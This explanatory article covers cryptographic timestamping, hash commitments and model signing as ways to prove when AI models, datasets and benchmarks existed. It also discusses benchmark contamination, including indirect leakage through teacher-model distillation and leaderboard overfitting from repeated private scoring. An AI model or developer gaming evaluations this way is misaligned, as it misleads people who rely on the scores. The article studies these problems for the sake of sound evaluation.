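# Proving When AI Models, Datasets and Evaluations Existed, and What Their Training Did Not See

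## Three claims about dates and why one is harder to prove

People who build and test AI often need to show when a digital file was created, whether it holds test questions for a language model, a collection of text, or the model itself. The date a computer gives a file is weak evidence because whoever controls the computer can change it. Cryptographers have had a better method since 1991. AI researchers have adopted it mostly because of a recurring worry that a model's training data included the questions later used to test it.

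A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program goes through a large amount of text and adjusts the weights a little at each step so that the model predicts the text better. The first stage, pretraining, uses web pages, books and code. Later stages use smaller collections, such as worked problems or examples of good answers. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which, they say, no data entered training. The later stages may have a later cutoff than pretraining.

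Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data. *Test of Time* (2025) explains that it matters because a model can then score well from memory, without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited test of whether models can repair real software, on the grounds that it was "increasingly contaminated". By September the leading system scored 97% on it, but nobody can tell from that score alone how much of it is skill.

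Arguments about such cases tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. Here, X is the thing in question and Y is another thing.

1. X existed by time T.
2. X did not exist before time T.
3. Y did not influence X.

A timestamp proves claim 1. The maker of X can prove claim 2 if they built X from something nobody could have known before T. When X is a model and Y is some data, claim 3 is a non-exposure claim, usually the one people care about. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports a dispute that also involves claim 3, over credit for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which the company denies any ties to other research.

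### By a date, and not before a date

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method of computing one, turns an input of any size into 256 bits. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or work back from a given hash to a file that fits it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) concludes that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time". So if a newspaper printed a hash on 1 March, and somebody later produces a file that matches it, the file existed by 1 March. The hash is only 64 characters long, even if the file is hundreds of gigabytes of model weights.

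Publishing the hash of a secret file creates a hash commitment, which the owner can open later by releasing the file. A good commitment is binding, meaning that the owner cannot open it to a different file, and hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the contents early. The hash function makes the commitment binding, but hiding takes another step when the secret is easy to guess. For example, an answer key to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4^10 possible versions, about a million, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all to find the one that matches. The owner therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number when releasing the file. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies this method to a model's weights and notes that the commitment establishes that a record is intact but does not prove that the training went as described.

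A timestamp is evidence that a given hash, and so the file behind it, existed no later than a certain time. The newspaper is the simplest kind. Stronger ones chain each stamp to its neighbours, so that a forger would have to alter records other people already hold. Even a perfect stamp does not show how old the file already was. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) points out that a document may exist for any length of time before somebody stamps it, so a stamp is in general only evidence against back-dating. The paper makes an exception for cases where stamping is part of making the thing, and gives the hypothetical example of a telephone switch that could not start the next call without information from the last one.

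For the opposite direction, Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) uses the example of kidnappers who photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. Nobody could have guessed the headlines the day before, so the photograph cannot be older than the paper. A random beacon serves the same purpose for computers by publishing numbers that nobody could predict before their release. The US standards institute NIST has run one since 2013. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) specifies its current form, which publishes 512 fresh random bits at fixed times, with a signature and a hash that ties them to the previous release. All past values stay public, so anyone can check one years later. A dishonest operator could compute values in advance, so the design allows for unpredictable outside values in the stream to limit how far ahead this is possible.

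In the photograph, the newspaper and the hostage are in the same scene. Adding a beacon value to a file creates no such connection, since anyone can paste today's value onto the end of a five-year-old file. Leichter (2014), in *Best internet crypto clock*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, explained that a beacon value helps date a process only if it is an input to that process. The post was a reply to John Kelsey, who had offered a good example. If an experiment uses the noon beacon value as its source of randomness and its results are timestamped at one o'clock, the experiment happened between noon and one.

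Proving that something was created on a given date requires showing both that it existed by then and that it did not exist earlier. *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues, describes a bank customer who signs a cheque dated some months ahead, uses it at once as security for a loan elsewhere, and enters it in a public record only when the written date arrives. The record correctly shows that the cheque existed by that date, but the customer signed it months earlier. Similarly, a team that writes an AI test in January and publishes its hash in March can make the test look newer than it is, whether or not they intend to.

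### Denying every path

Claims 1 and 2 each need only one good piece of evidence, either a timestamp or a beacon value in the right place. Claim 3 is that no path leads from Y to X, so proving it requires ruling out every possible path.

A developer can combine the hashes of a million training documents into one published hash, and later prove that a particular document is among them by revealing about twenty other hashes. To prove that a document is absent, the developer has to reveal the whole list or have sorted it in advance. Even then, the proof covers only that exact document, because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes, a small change of wording produces a different hash while the meaning stays the same. Outsiders seldom have even the list, because most developers of leading models do not release their training data.

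*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes by which information about an answer can reach a model. The first is that the training data may contain the test item itself, in any wording. Keeping the test private closes only this route. The training data may also contain the source material used to write the item, or a later report of the outcome that the item asks the model to predict. The item may be new but follow a familiar pattern. Finally, the model may look up the answer during the test.

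Even the first route is hard to check. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open-source models, searched all their training data for text from 208 benchmarks, counting any run of eight matching tokens (words or pieces of words). They found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any one part of the data. They acknowledge that this method misses test items that have been paraphrased or translated (*K2-Horizon*, 2026), so the low figure counts only near-verbatim copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked in the open training data of another model, Olmo 3, for the equivalents that this method misses. They found an equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the CodeForces contest problems they checked. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these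 equivalents.

Some of that is surely coincidence. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have been writing independently of MBPP for decades. But a search of the data cannot distinguish coincidence from copying, and both may have the same effect on scores, so even coincidental matches are a problem for a non-exposure claim. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded items from a reasoning test, at the rate of duplication they estimated for real training data. Accuracy on other items from the same test rose by 10 to 11 points.

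Test questions can also affect a model indirectly, through a second model. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, and the teacher may have been trained on the test. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had them write answers to unrelated everyday prompts, and trained students on those answers. One small student went from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA, while the same student trained with a clean teacher did not improve. When they repeated the experiment with teachers that produced only sequences of numbers, the student still reached 29.8%. This is weaker evidence, because a clean teacher's numbers took the student to 28.3%, a difference of only three questions out of 198. The result with ordinary prose is more worrying and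 closer to what developers do. No search for test questions in the student's training data would have found any.

Even if a developer never sees a hidden test, each score the organiser reports reveals a little about the answers, and the developer can keep whichever version of the model did better. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk. A whole-number score out of 100 carries less than seven bits of information, but 10,000 scores can together reveal much more. The practical harm is less clear. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that model and test stop being independent once feedback guides the choice of model, but it also cites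 an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. The influence may therefore often be small, but it would still be wrong to describe it as "no influence".

### The order of existence

The one general way to prove claim 3 without inspecting any paths from Y to X is to show that X was fixed before Y existed. Y then cannot have influenced X, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Paraphrases of Y, hints about it and the outputs of models trained on it all come later than Y, so the same proof rules out influence through them and through any path nobody has thought of.

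Proving that X came before Y requires both of the easier claims: that X existed by some date, and that Y did not exist before some later date. People tend to forget to prove the claim about Y.

The argument also does not rule out that X was trained on the older material that went into Y. If a medical test draws its questions from published case reports, a model fixed the day before the test was written may have been trained on every report. The argument covers only the model's weights, not what the model can find while it is running. Angulo and colleagues note that a model with web access can look up the answers to a test released after its cutoff.

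When Y is older than X but was secret, dates cannot show that Y did not influence X. Y might be a private test from 2024 or a mathematician's unpublished draft, and X any model trained afterwards. A timestamp on Y does not help the developer, because it proves only that Y existed early enough to influence X. The developer has to argue instead that Y stayed secret, which depends on how people behaved. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that, to run a private test on a model hosted only on its developer's servers, testers must send the questions there, trust the developer not to change its data policies, and trust every researcher who handles the questions to make no mistakes.

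### An invented timeline

Suppose the following happens in a single year.

- **1 March.** Developer A finishes a model and publishes a timestamped hash of its weights.
- **10 March.** A group of researchers writes a test. They use the noon beacon value to generate the names and numbers in the questions, and publish a timestamped hash of the finished test that evening.
- **1 June.** Developer B publishes a timestamped hash of a second model's weights, and states that its training cutoff was 28 February.

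Later the researchers run both models on the test, with no internet access, and both score 90%.

The hash of 1 March proves that A's weights existed by that day. It doesn't show what A trained on, but the argument doesn't need it to. The beacon value proves that the questions, with those names and numbers, did not exist before noon on 10 March. The evening's hash proves that they existed by then and that nobody has altered them since. Provided that the weights the researchers ran match the hash of 1 March, the test did not influence A. Without the beacon value, the proof would be incomplete, because the group might have written the questions in January and leaked a copy. Even with the beacon value, the proof shows only that these particular questions are new. If the researchers worked out the question templates in the winter, A could have trained on those.

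The hash of 1 June proves that B's weights existed by 1 June, which is 83 days after the test. It does not verify the cutoff of 28 February, which is B's own statement. As *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) notes, a stated cutoff does not list all the training documents. B may have meant only pretraining and continued with later stages in April. It may have trained on the output of another model that had already been trained on the test. The cutoff may also be accurate and the 90% fairly earned. The record contains no evidence that B's training included the test, but it doesn't rule that out. A timestamped hash of the same weights from before 10 March would have ruled it out, but B cannot produce one in June.

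## Timestamping digital files, from 1991

Before computers, inventors who wanted to prove the date of an idea kept a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, or mailed themselves a sealed letter and left it unopened. Both methods work because tampering with paper usually leaves signs, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, two researchers at the telephone research company Bellcore, proposed a way to date the data itself, regardless of the disk it is stored on. They start with a scheme that does not quite work and fix it in steps.

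### From a deposit box to a chain

Haber and Stornetta call their starting point a "digital safety-deposit box". A customer sends a document to a timestamping service, which records the date and keeps a copy to compare with the customer's version later. This scheme has four faults. The service and an eavesdropper can both read the document. Long documents cost a lot to send and store. The service may damage its copy or record the wrong date. Nothing stops the service from conspiring with a customer to lie about the date.

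Hashing solves the problems of privacy and size, because the customer sends only the hash. The service adds the date and time, signs them together with the hash, and returns the result. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signing solves most of the problem of incompetence, because the customer can check the details immediately and the service needs no archive, but the service can still sign a false date.

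To prevent this, the service puts information from each certificate into the next one. In reply to request number n, it signs the certificate

```
C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n)
```

Here t_n is the time, id_n is the customer's number, y_n is the hash the customer sent, and L_n is the linking information:

```
L_n = (t_{n-1}, id_{n-1}, y_{n-1}, H(L_{n-1}))
```

H is a hash function. L_n contains the previous customer's time, number and hash, along with a hash of the previous linking information, which in turn depends on everything before it. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the nth customer who the next customer is.

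Suppose that on Wednesday a customer bribes the service to date a document to Monday. Other customers already hold Monday's certificates, and each one contains the hash from the certificate before it. To fit the new document between two of them, the service would have to find two different inputs with the same hash (a collision). The service can't date the document to Friday either, because a Friday certificate has to contain the hash from the request just before it, which nobody knows on Wednesday. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next customer for their certificate, check that it contains y_n, and continue down the chain.

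The only remaining attack is for the service to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust "the most suspicious challenger". The scheme also depends on customers keeping their certificates, so Haber and Stornetta offer a variant that links each certificate to several earlier ones. They also describe a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash determines, in effect at random, which customers must sign the date. A forger would then need a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If half of all customers were corrupt and each stamp needed 100 signatures, the forger would have to try about 10^30 hashes.

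The chain shows that a document was stamped after the previous request and before the next. The document itself may be older, unless it cannot be created without the stamp, as with calls through Haber and Stornetta's telephone switch. They suggest stock trades as another example, where each trade would require linking information from the one before.

Buldas, Laud and colleagues apply this idea to signatures in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*. The signer timestamps a fresh random number, adds that timestamp to the document, signs the result, and then timestamps the signature. The document must have been signed between the two timestamps, though its text may be much older.

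### Hash trees

Checking a long chain is slow. Buldas and colleagues note that verifying the order of two distant certificates can take as much work as building the whole chain did. Bayer and colleagues reduced the work in 1992 by using a hash tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of encryption keys. With eight files, the service hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left:

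```
                     root
           h1234               h5678
       h12       h34       h56       h78
     h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The service publishes only the root. To prove later that file 3 was in the tree, its owner needs the file and three sibling hashes, with a note of the side each one goes on:

- **h4**, on the right, which combines with h3 to give h34
- **h12**, on the left, which combines with h34 to give h1234
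- **h5678**, on the right, which combines with h1234 to give the root

Anyone can hash the file, carry out the three combinations and compare the result with the published root. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. They don't reveal the contents of the other seven files, and doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof. A tree does not prove the order in which files arrived within one round. Buldas and colleagues point out that users have to trust the service for that.

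### Newspapers, authorities, Bitcoin and logs

The root still has to go somewhere nobody can alter it. Haber and Stornetta used the classified notices of the Sunday *New York Times*. In a message that May (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *coming soon*, Haber wrote that they had been printing roots there weekly for "over two years now". By then Bellcore had set up a company, Surety, to sell the service. The service opened in 1995 and built a new tree every second. Surety hashes each root with the previous one. According to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber told an audience that the printed number therefore depends on every request since 1995.

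Printing the hashes in a newspaper prevents the attack with an invented chain, because a doubter only has to follow the chain to a printed hash. Users still have to trust the newspaper to last and to show every reader the same hash, and trust Surety not to turn customers away, as Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, explains. Forging thousands of library copies would be hard, so the date is very secure, but only to within a week. A more exact time depends on Surety's own records, or on outsiders who saved the roots produced between printings.

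The internet standard for timestamps, RFC 3161, drops the chain and returns to plain signing. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines an authority that receives a hash, adds the time from a trustworthy clock, and signs both. The authority must not put the customer's identity in the stamp, and it should refuse hashes from a function it knows to be weak. The stamp can include a margin of error, and IETF's *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003) sets a baseline of one second or better. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its stamps, two stamps show which file came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins.

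This is far more precise than a weekly newspaper, but the user has to trust the authority completely. Buldas and colleagues had already pointed out that, with plain signing, nobody can check that the authority signed at the time it stated, and that anyone who steals its secret key can create stamps for any past date, which makes the honest old stamps doubtful too. A user can reduce the risk by collecting stamps from two unrelated authorities.

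OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd released in 2016, needs no such authority. Bitcoin keeps its public ledger as a chain of blocks, each containing a hash of the one before, and adds a block about every ten minutes. An OpenTimestamps server builds a tree from the hashes that users submit and puts the tree's root into a single Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin builds another tree from the transactions in each block, and the block's header contains that tree's root and a time. The user's proof is the list of hashes that leads from the file to the header. Todd judges that the time in a header is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

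Bitcoin makes an invented chain extremely expensive to produce. Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner explain in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions* that someone working alone can usually fabricate a record and present it as old. But each Bitcoin block takes a huge amount of computation, so a forger would have to redo the work for every later block and also overtake the honest miners, whose computers produce the blocks. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* estimated in 2017 that redoing a single day's blocks would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in energy, even with no competition. Users therefore have to trust that no attacker has more computing power than the honest miners.

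The proof itself is easier to lose. OpenTimestamps returns a stamp within about a second, but the stamp isn't a proof until a server completes it, so the user should download the finished version some hours later. Gwern's *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* describes a similar service, OriginStamp. To check one of its stamps, a user had to look up that day's list of hashes in its archive. OriginStamp has since closed, and anyone who had not saved the list may have lost the proof.

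A transparency log is a public hash tree to which the operator can only add entries. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root, and can prove that each new tree contains all of the old one. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, lists the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can discover a false one. An operator who deletes an old entry, or inserts a new one among the old, risks exposure by anyone who saved an earlier root. An entry's date may be exact to the second, but it comes from the operator's clock or a separate timestamping authority. Outsiders can independently check only that the entry is at least as old as the first root containing it that somebody else saved. They also have to compare roots with each other, in case the operator is showing them different trees.

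With any of these methods, a customer can still stamp several contradictory files and later show only the convenient one.

### Signing model weights

Many developers publish their weights on hubs, websites where anyone can download models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) warned that users of hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could not tell whether an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to produce. They announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool hashes the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. According to NVIDIA, the manifest covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If anyone changes one of these files, the signature no longer matches.

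The developer can sign with a private key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user then checks the model against the identity its publisher claims. A private key shows who signed but doesn't prove when, because its holder can sign today and write last year's date. The developer does not control the date of a log entry, and can get the same benefit with a private key by timestamping the signature.

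NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its own catalogue, NGC. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says that NGC and Google's Kaggle, both major hubs, are adopting the standard. OpenSSF credits contributors from Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others, although helping to write a standard does not commit a company to signing its models. Signatures for datasets were still only planned at the launch in April 2025. That September, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) set out a broader aim of tamper-proof records about models.

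Google (2025) describes the benefit of signing a model as assurance that an application is using exactly the model its developers created. That assurance holds only from the moment of signing. If a company signs just before release, the signature dates from close to publication, which may be months after training ended. The signature also does not show what the model was trained on. Showing that would require at least a log of the training run, recorded as it happened.

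The larger gap concerns models that people use over the internet. Suppose a company publishes a timestamped hash of its weights on 1 March, and researchers write a test on 10 March and send the questions to the company's servers in June. By then the company may have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places ahead of each user's message, and the new prompt might contain hints about the test. It may also have connected the model to tools, such as a search engine that can find the answers. Neither change alters the weights or their hash. The company may even have replaced the weights with newer ones under the same product name. The researchers see only the answers and cannot hash the files on the company's servers to check which weights it is using.

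Even an honest company could run files whose hashes aren't in its manifest. Many services run a compressed copy of the weights to save money, and the compressed files have a different hash even though the model behaves almost identically. The company could add the compressed files, the system prompt and a list of tools to its manifest. That would commit it to a specific claim about what it runs, but outsiders would still have to trust that claim unless they ran the hashed files themselves.

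### Text from before the chatbots

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, readers have often been unable to tell whether a person wrote a given text. A timestamp proving that the text existed before then rules out ChatGPT and any later chatbot as its author. Johnson (2021), in *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, stamped an online journal with OpenTimestamps for this reason, arguing that no AI of the time could have written it. That argument depends on a judgement about what AI could do at the time, as well as on the date. A stamp from 2021 is good evidence of human authorship, but it does not rule out AI authorship, because GPT-3 had been producing fluent paragraphs since 2020.

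A stamp from 2017 is better, because no program then could write a convincing long article and hardly anyone had a reason to plant fake human writing for readers in the 2020s. In that year Todd took the hashes of 750 million files from the Internet Archive, a large online library, combined them into one tree and placed the root in a single Bitcoin transaction. An inclusion proof for one of these files needs about 30 sibling hashes, less than a kilobyte. Haber and Stornetta call files like these "tamper-unpredictable", because the knowledge or the motive needed to alter them appears only long after the stamp.

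An archive's own dates are weaker evidence. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives the example of a NASA page that a private web archive captured in July 2017. The capture first showed a carbon dioxide level of 406.31 parts per million, but by October the same capture, with the same date, showed 270.31. A hash timestamped elsewhere in July would have exposed the change if it covered the whole page. Gwern notes that people often timestamp only a page's main file, although changes to its images or scripts can also alter what a reader sees.

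The 2017 stamp has turned out to be hard to use. On the social network Mastodon, the user verpcr told Todd, who posts as pete, that the web page hosting the proofs had been down for over five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress in getting the Internet Archive to adopt timestamps. The root is still in the Bitcoin ledger, but proving anything about a particular file also requires its sibling hashes, which would have to come from a saved proof or from rebuilding the tree with the full list of hashes.

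A forum post, *timestamping through the Singularity*, describes a similar effort for about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. To avoid downloading around 100 terabytes, the writer stamped lists of hashes that other people had already made for sharing the collections. According to the post, the stamp is useful only if the texts, the lists and the proofs all survive and the hash functions remain mostly unbroken. The lists include an item from October 2023, so the stamp cannot show that any of the texts are older than ChatGPT. The writer was instead worried that a future AI might rewrite the historical record.

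### When a hash function breaks

Hash functions become less secure as mathematicians find faster attacks and computers improve. Haber and Stornetta observed that this is a bigger problem for timestamps than for payments. If a bank's hash function fails, the transfers it has already made are still valid, but when a timestamping service's hash function fails, every timestamp made with it comes into question.

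SHA-1 was the usual choice of hash function for nearly two decades. In 2017 researchers produced a SHA-1 collision, and OpenTimestamps now comes with an example in which one proof fits two different files. Todd argues in *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps* that the proof is still sound, because an attacker who creates a collision finds both files at the same time, so both existed before the stamp. Forging an old stamp would take a preimage attack, in which the attacker starts from an existing hash and finds a new file to match it. According to Todd, the only well-known hash function broken by such an attack is Snefru-2, which dates from 1990.

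Gwern is less reassuring, and writes that SHA-1 timestamps "no longer prove as much as they used to". The two views are compatible, because a SHA-1 stamp still shows that a file existed but no longer ties its owner to a single file. Someone who commits to a secret answer key with SHA-1 could prepare two versions with the same hash and later reveal whichever is more convenient. Schneier (2020), in *New SHA-1 Attack*, quotes researchers who similarly made two encryption keys in different people's names, so that a signature on one was also valid on the other. Nobody has found a collision for SHA-256, the function that OpenTimestamps normally uses. If it weakens, Todd expects collisions to come first, leaving a few years to switch to something better.

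Owners can use those years to stamp their files again. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta suggested stamping the old certificate with a new hash function before the old function broke. This was a mistake, and they corrected it with Bayer a year later. The old certificate contains only the file's old hash, so once the old function breaks, a forger may find another file with the same hash, and the renewed certificate would fit that file too. The owner has to stamp the file and its old certificate together. Since nobody could forge a certificate before the break, the new stamp preserves the original date.

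Johnson proposes the same remedy in case miners ever abandon Bitcoin, since its history would then be easy to rewrite. Somebody would have to stamp the entire ledger in a successor ledger while Bitcoin was still secure. If Bitcoin became insecure before that was done, all the old stamps would be worthless.

Renewal requires the original file, not just its hash. If a company publishes the hash of a secret model, only someone who has the weights can renew the stamp, so the company has to keep an exact copy of them for as long as the date might matter.

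## Hashed predictions and discoveries, and the problem of selective disclosure

People sometimes want credit for knowing something before they are ready to say what it is. A forecaster may not want to influence an election, and someone who finds a security flaw should not describe it before there is a fix. Seventeenth-century astronomers used anagrams for this. In 1610 Galileo circulated a string of letters that unscrambled to an announcement about Saturn, but Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence about two moons of Mars. Unlike an anagram, a hash commitment binds its author to one message. The author hashes the written claim together with a long random number, publishes the hash, and releases the claim and the number when the claim can be public.

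Without the random number, a short claim is as easy to guess from its hash as the answer key to a multiple-choice test. If someone who finds a software flaw hashes only the program's name and a standard label for the type of flaw, an attacker can hash every combination until one matches, and so learn which program has the flaw and what type it is.

The hash fixes the wording of a claim, however vague. "Markets will be nervous in the autumn" is as easy to commit to as an exact figure.

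### A perfect record from 1,024 hashes

Ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year have 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer sheets. A forecaster with no insight can write all of them, add a different random number to each, and publish the 1,024 hashes under various names. At the end of the year, exactly one sheet is perfect. The forecaster reveals that one and never mentions the others. Anyone who checks it will find that the file matches the hash, the date is correct, and all ten answers are right.

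With fewer sheets the trick works less often. The chance of holding a perfect one is N/1,024 for N different sheets, so 100 hashes give about 10%. A nearly perfect record is cheaper, since 128 well-chosen sheets guarantee one with at least nine right answers. (Sixteen sheets can cover seven of the questions so that any outcome differs from one of them in at most one answer. Combining each with all eight possible answers to the other three questions gives 128.)

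Selective disclosure means opening only the commitments that turned out well. An opened hash proves that its claim existed, but it gives no information about the commitments that nobody opened.

Counting published hashes does not always help, because a hash tree can put all 1,024 sheets under one root. The forecaster can publish only the root and later reveal one sheet, along with the ten sibling hashes that connect it to the root. A careful reader should therefore insist on seeing everything behind a published hash, not just an inclusion proof for one part.

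### One hash for twelve winners

With a weak hash function, a forecaster can commit to several predictions under one hash without using a tree. On 30 November 2007, in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) claimed to have correctly predicted the next president using a Sony PlayStation 3. They published only an MD5 hash of the prediction, saying they did not want to influence voters. MD5 was still widely used at the time. Further down the page, they admitted that they had prepared twelve PDFs with that same hash, each naming a different winner. They showed ten, including those for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and withheld two as a puzzle for readers.

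Researchers had known how to make MD5 collisions since 2004, but the early methods worked only for two nearly identical files. Stevens and colleagues used a stronger method, which starts from any two documents and computes extra data that gives them the same hash. They made twelve PDFs, each naming a different candidate, and put the extra data in a hidden image inside each one. They merged the documents in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on, which took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one PC. Someone who examined a single PDF bit by bit would find only one name in it.

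A correspondent on a cryptography mailing list called this a "parlor trick" because no reputable certifier would vouch for someone else's document if it contained a hidden image. De Weger (2007), in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, conceded that the attack on certificates works only if a certifier would do so. The objection has some force for certificates, but a prediction has no certifier, and the person who makes the file is the one with a motive to cheat. Using SHA-256 or SHA-3 prevents the trick but does not stop a forecaster from publishing 1,024 separate hashes.

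### The Mythos Preview hashes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims hard to check, and published SHA-3 hashes of files they were keeping secret.

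The appendix lists 15 hashes, seven of written reports and eight of proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real. The flaws are in web browsers, operating systems, phone lock screens, cryptography libraries and a program that keeps cloud customers' machines apart. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For any flaw reported by 7 April, that period ended by 20 August. The list gives no reporting dates, so outsiders cannot tell when each document is due.

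It is unclear how many of the 15 hashes Anthropic has opened. In mid-July its post still showed all of them as hashes, though some may have linked to documents by then. Even after a flaw becomes public, Anthropic has to release the exact file it hashed to open the hash.

Until then, as Carlini and colleagues note, the files "could be empty". Releasing a file would prove that Anthropic had it on 7 April, and anyone could try the proof of concept on the old version of the software to see whether the flaw was real. That would not show what the model contributed, because a file has the same hash whether a model or a human expert wrote it. Carlini and colleagues write that they put the model in a container with no internet access, gave it a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability, and that in almost all cases nobody helped it after that. For the browser exploits, which account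 for two of the hashes, they write that they worked with the model to make the attacks more severe.

Better evidence would be a log of each run, hashed as it happened, or a repeat of the search by outsiders. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. This casts doubt on how special Mythos Preview is, but it is weak evidence about whether the smaller models could have discovered the flaws on their own, because a flaw is much easier to find once somebody has published where it is.

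Carlini and colleagues also make a non-exposure claim, arguing that a previously unknown flaw cannot have been in the model's training data, so the model must have discovered it. This holds only if nobody else had written about the flaw first. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) pointed to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which Aisle had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 published findings that had a fix before Anthropic's report. Anthropic may well have found these independently and been slow to report them. If outsiders had seen a hash of a finding before the fix appeared, that would prove Anthropic did not get the finding from the fix.

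### A registry that keeps the failures

When a company picks fifteen hashes for a blog post, readers cannot tell how many other claims it had. One remedy is a public registry that keeps every commitment, opened or not. Anthropic started one on 22 May 2026 for flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November it contained 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). The registry is separate from the April list, and its hashes are of different documents.

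According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding or discovers that two findings are the same flaw, it keeps the entry and labels it. Any edit to a finding creates a new hash and a new entry. The hashed fields include no random number, but they do include a long description and steps to reproduce the flaw, which nobody is likely to guess word for word.

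These rules let critics count the failures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 419 withdrawn entries and more than 1,600 duplicates, but only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that VulnCheck's criticism is partly based on misreading the figures. Nobody could have made or disputed such counts using the April hashes alone.

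The registry still leaves out most of what the models produced. Anthropic adds only findings that it has reported or plans to report, and fewer than a fifth of its 37,966 candidates have a hash. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises the more severe ones for review, so that rate may not apply to the other 31,590. The registry can also leave out successes. KIberblick notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model on their own software and fix what they find quietly, without it entering the registry.

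The registry's dates are weaker evidence than they look. In May Anthropic described the hashes as a way to prove when it had committed to each finding. In the November version it dropped this claim and explained that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity found that by September Anthropic had updated the registry only twice, in bulk. As with a transparency log, outsiders can rely only on the date of the earliest copy saved by someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by timestamping each hash on the day it is made.

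### Declared numbers and fixed schedules

A forecaster can also declare in advance how many commitments there will be and agree that any left unopened count as wrong. The 1,024-hash trick then fails, because the average score across all the sheets is exactly five out of ten, the same as expected from tossing a coin. The rule works only if readers can tell which commitments come from the same person. Otherwise the forecaster can create 1,024 accounts and declare a single commitment on each.

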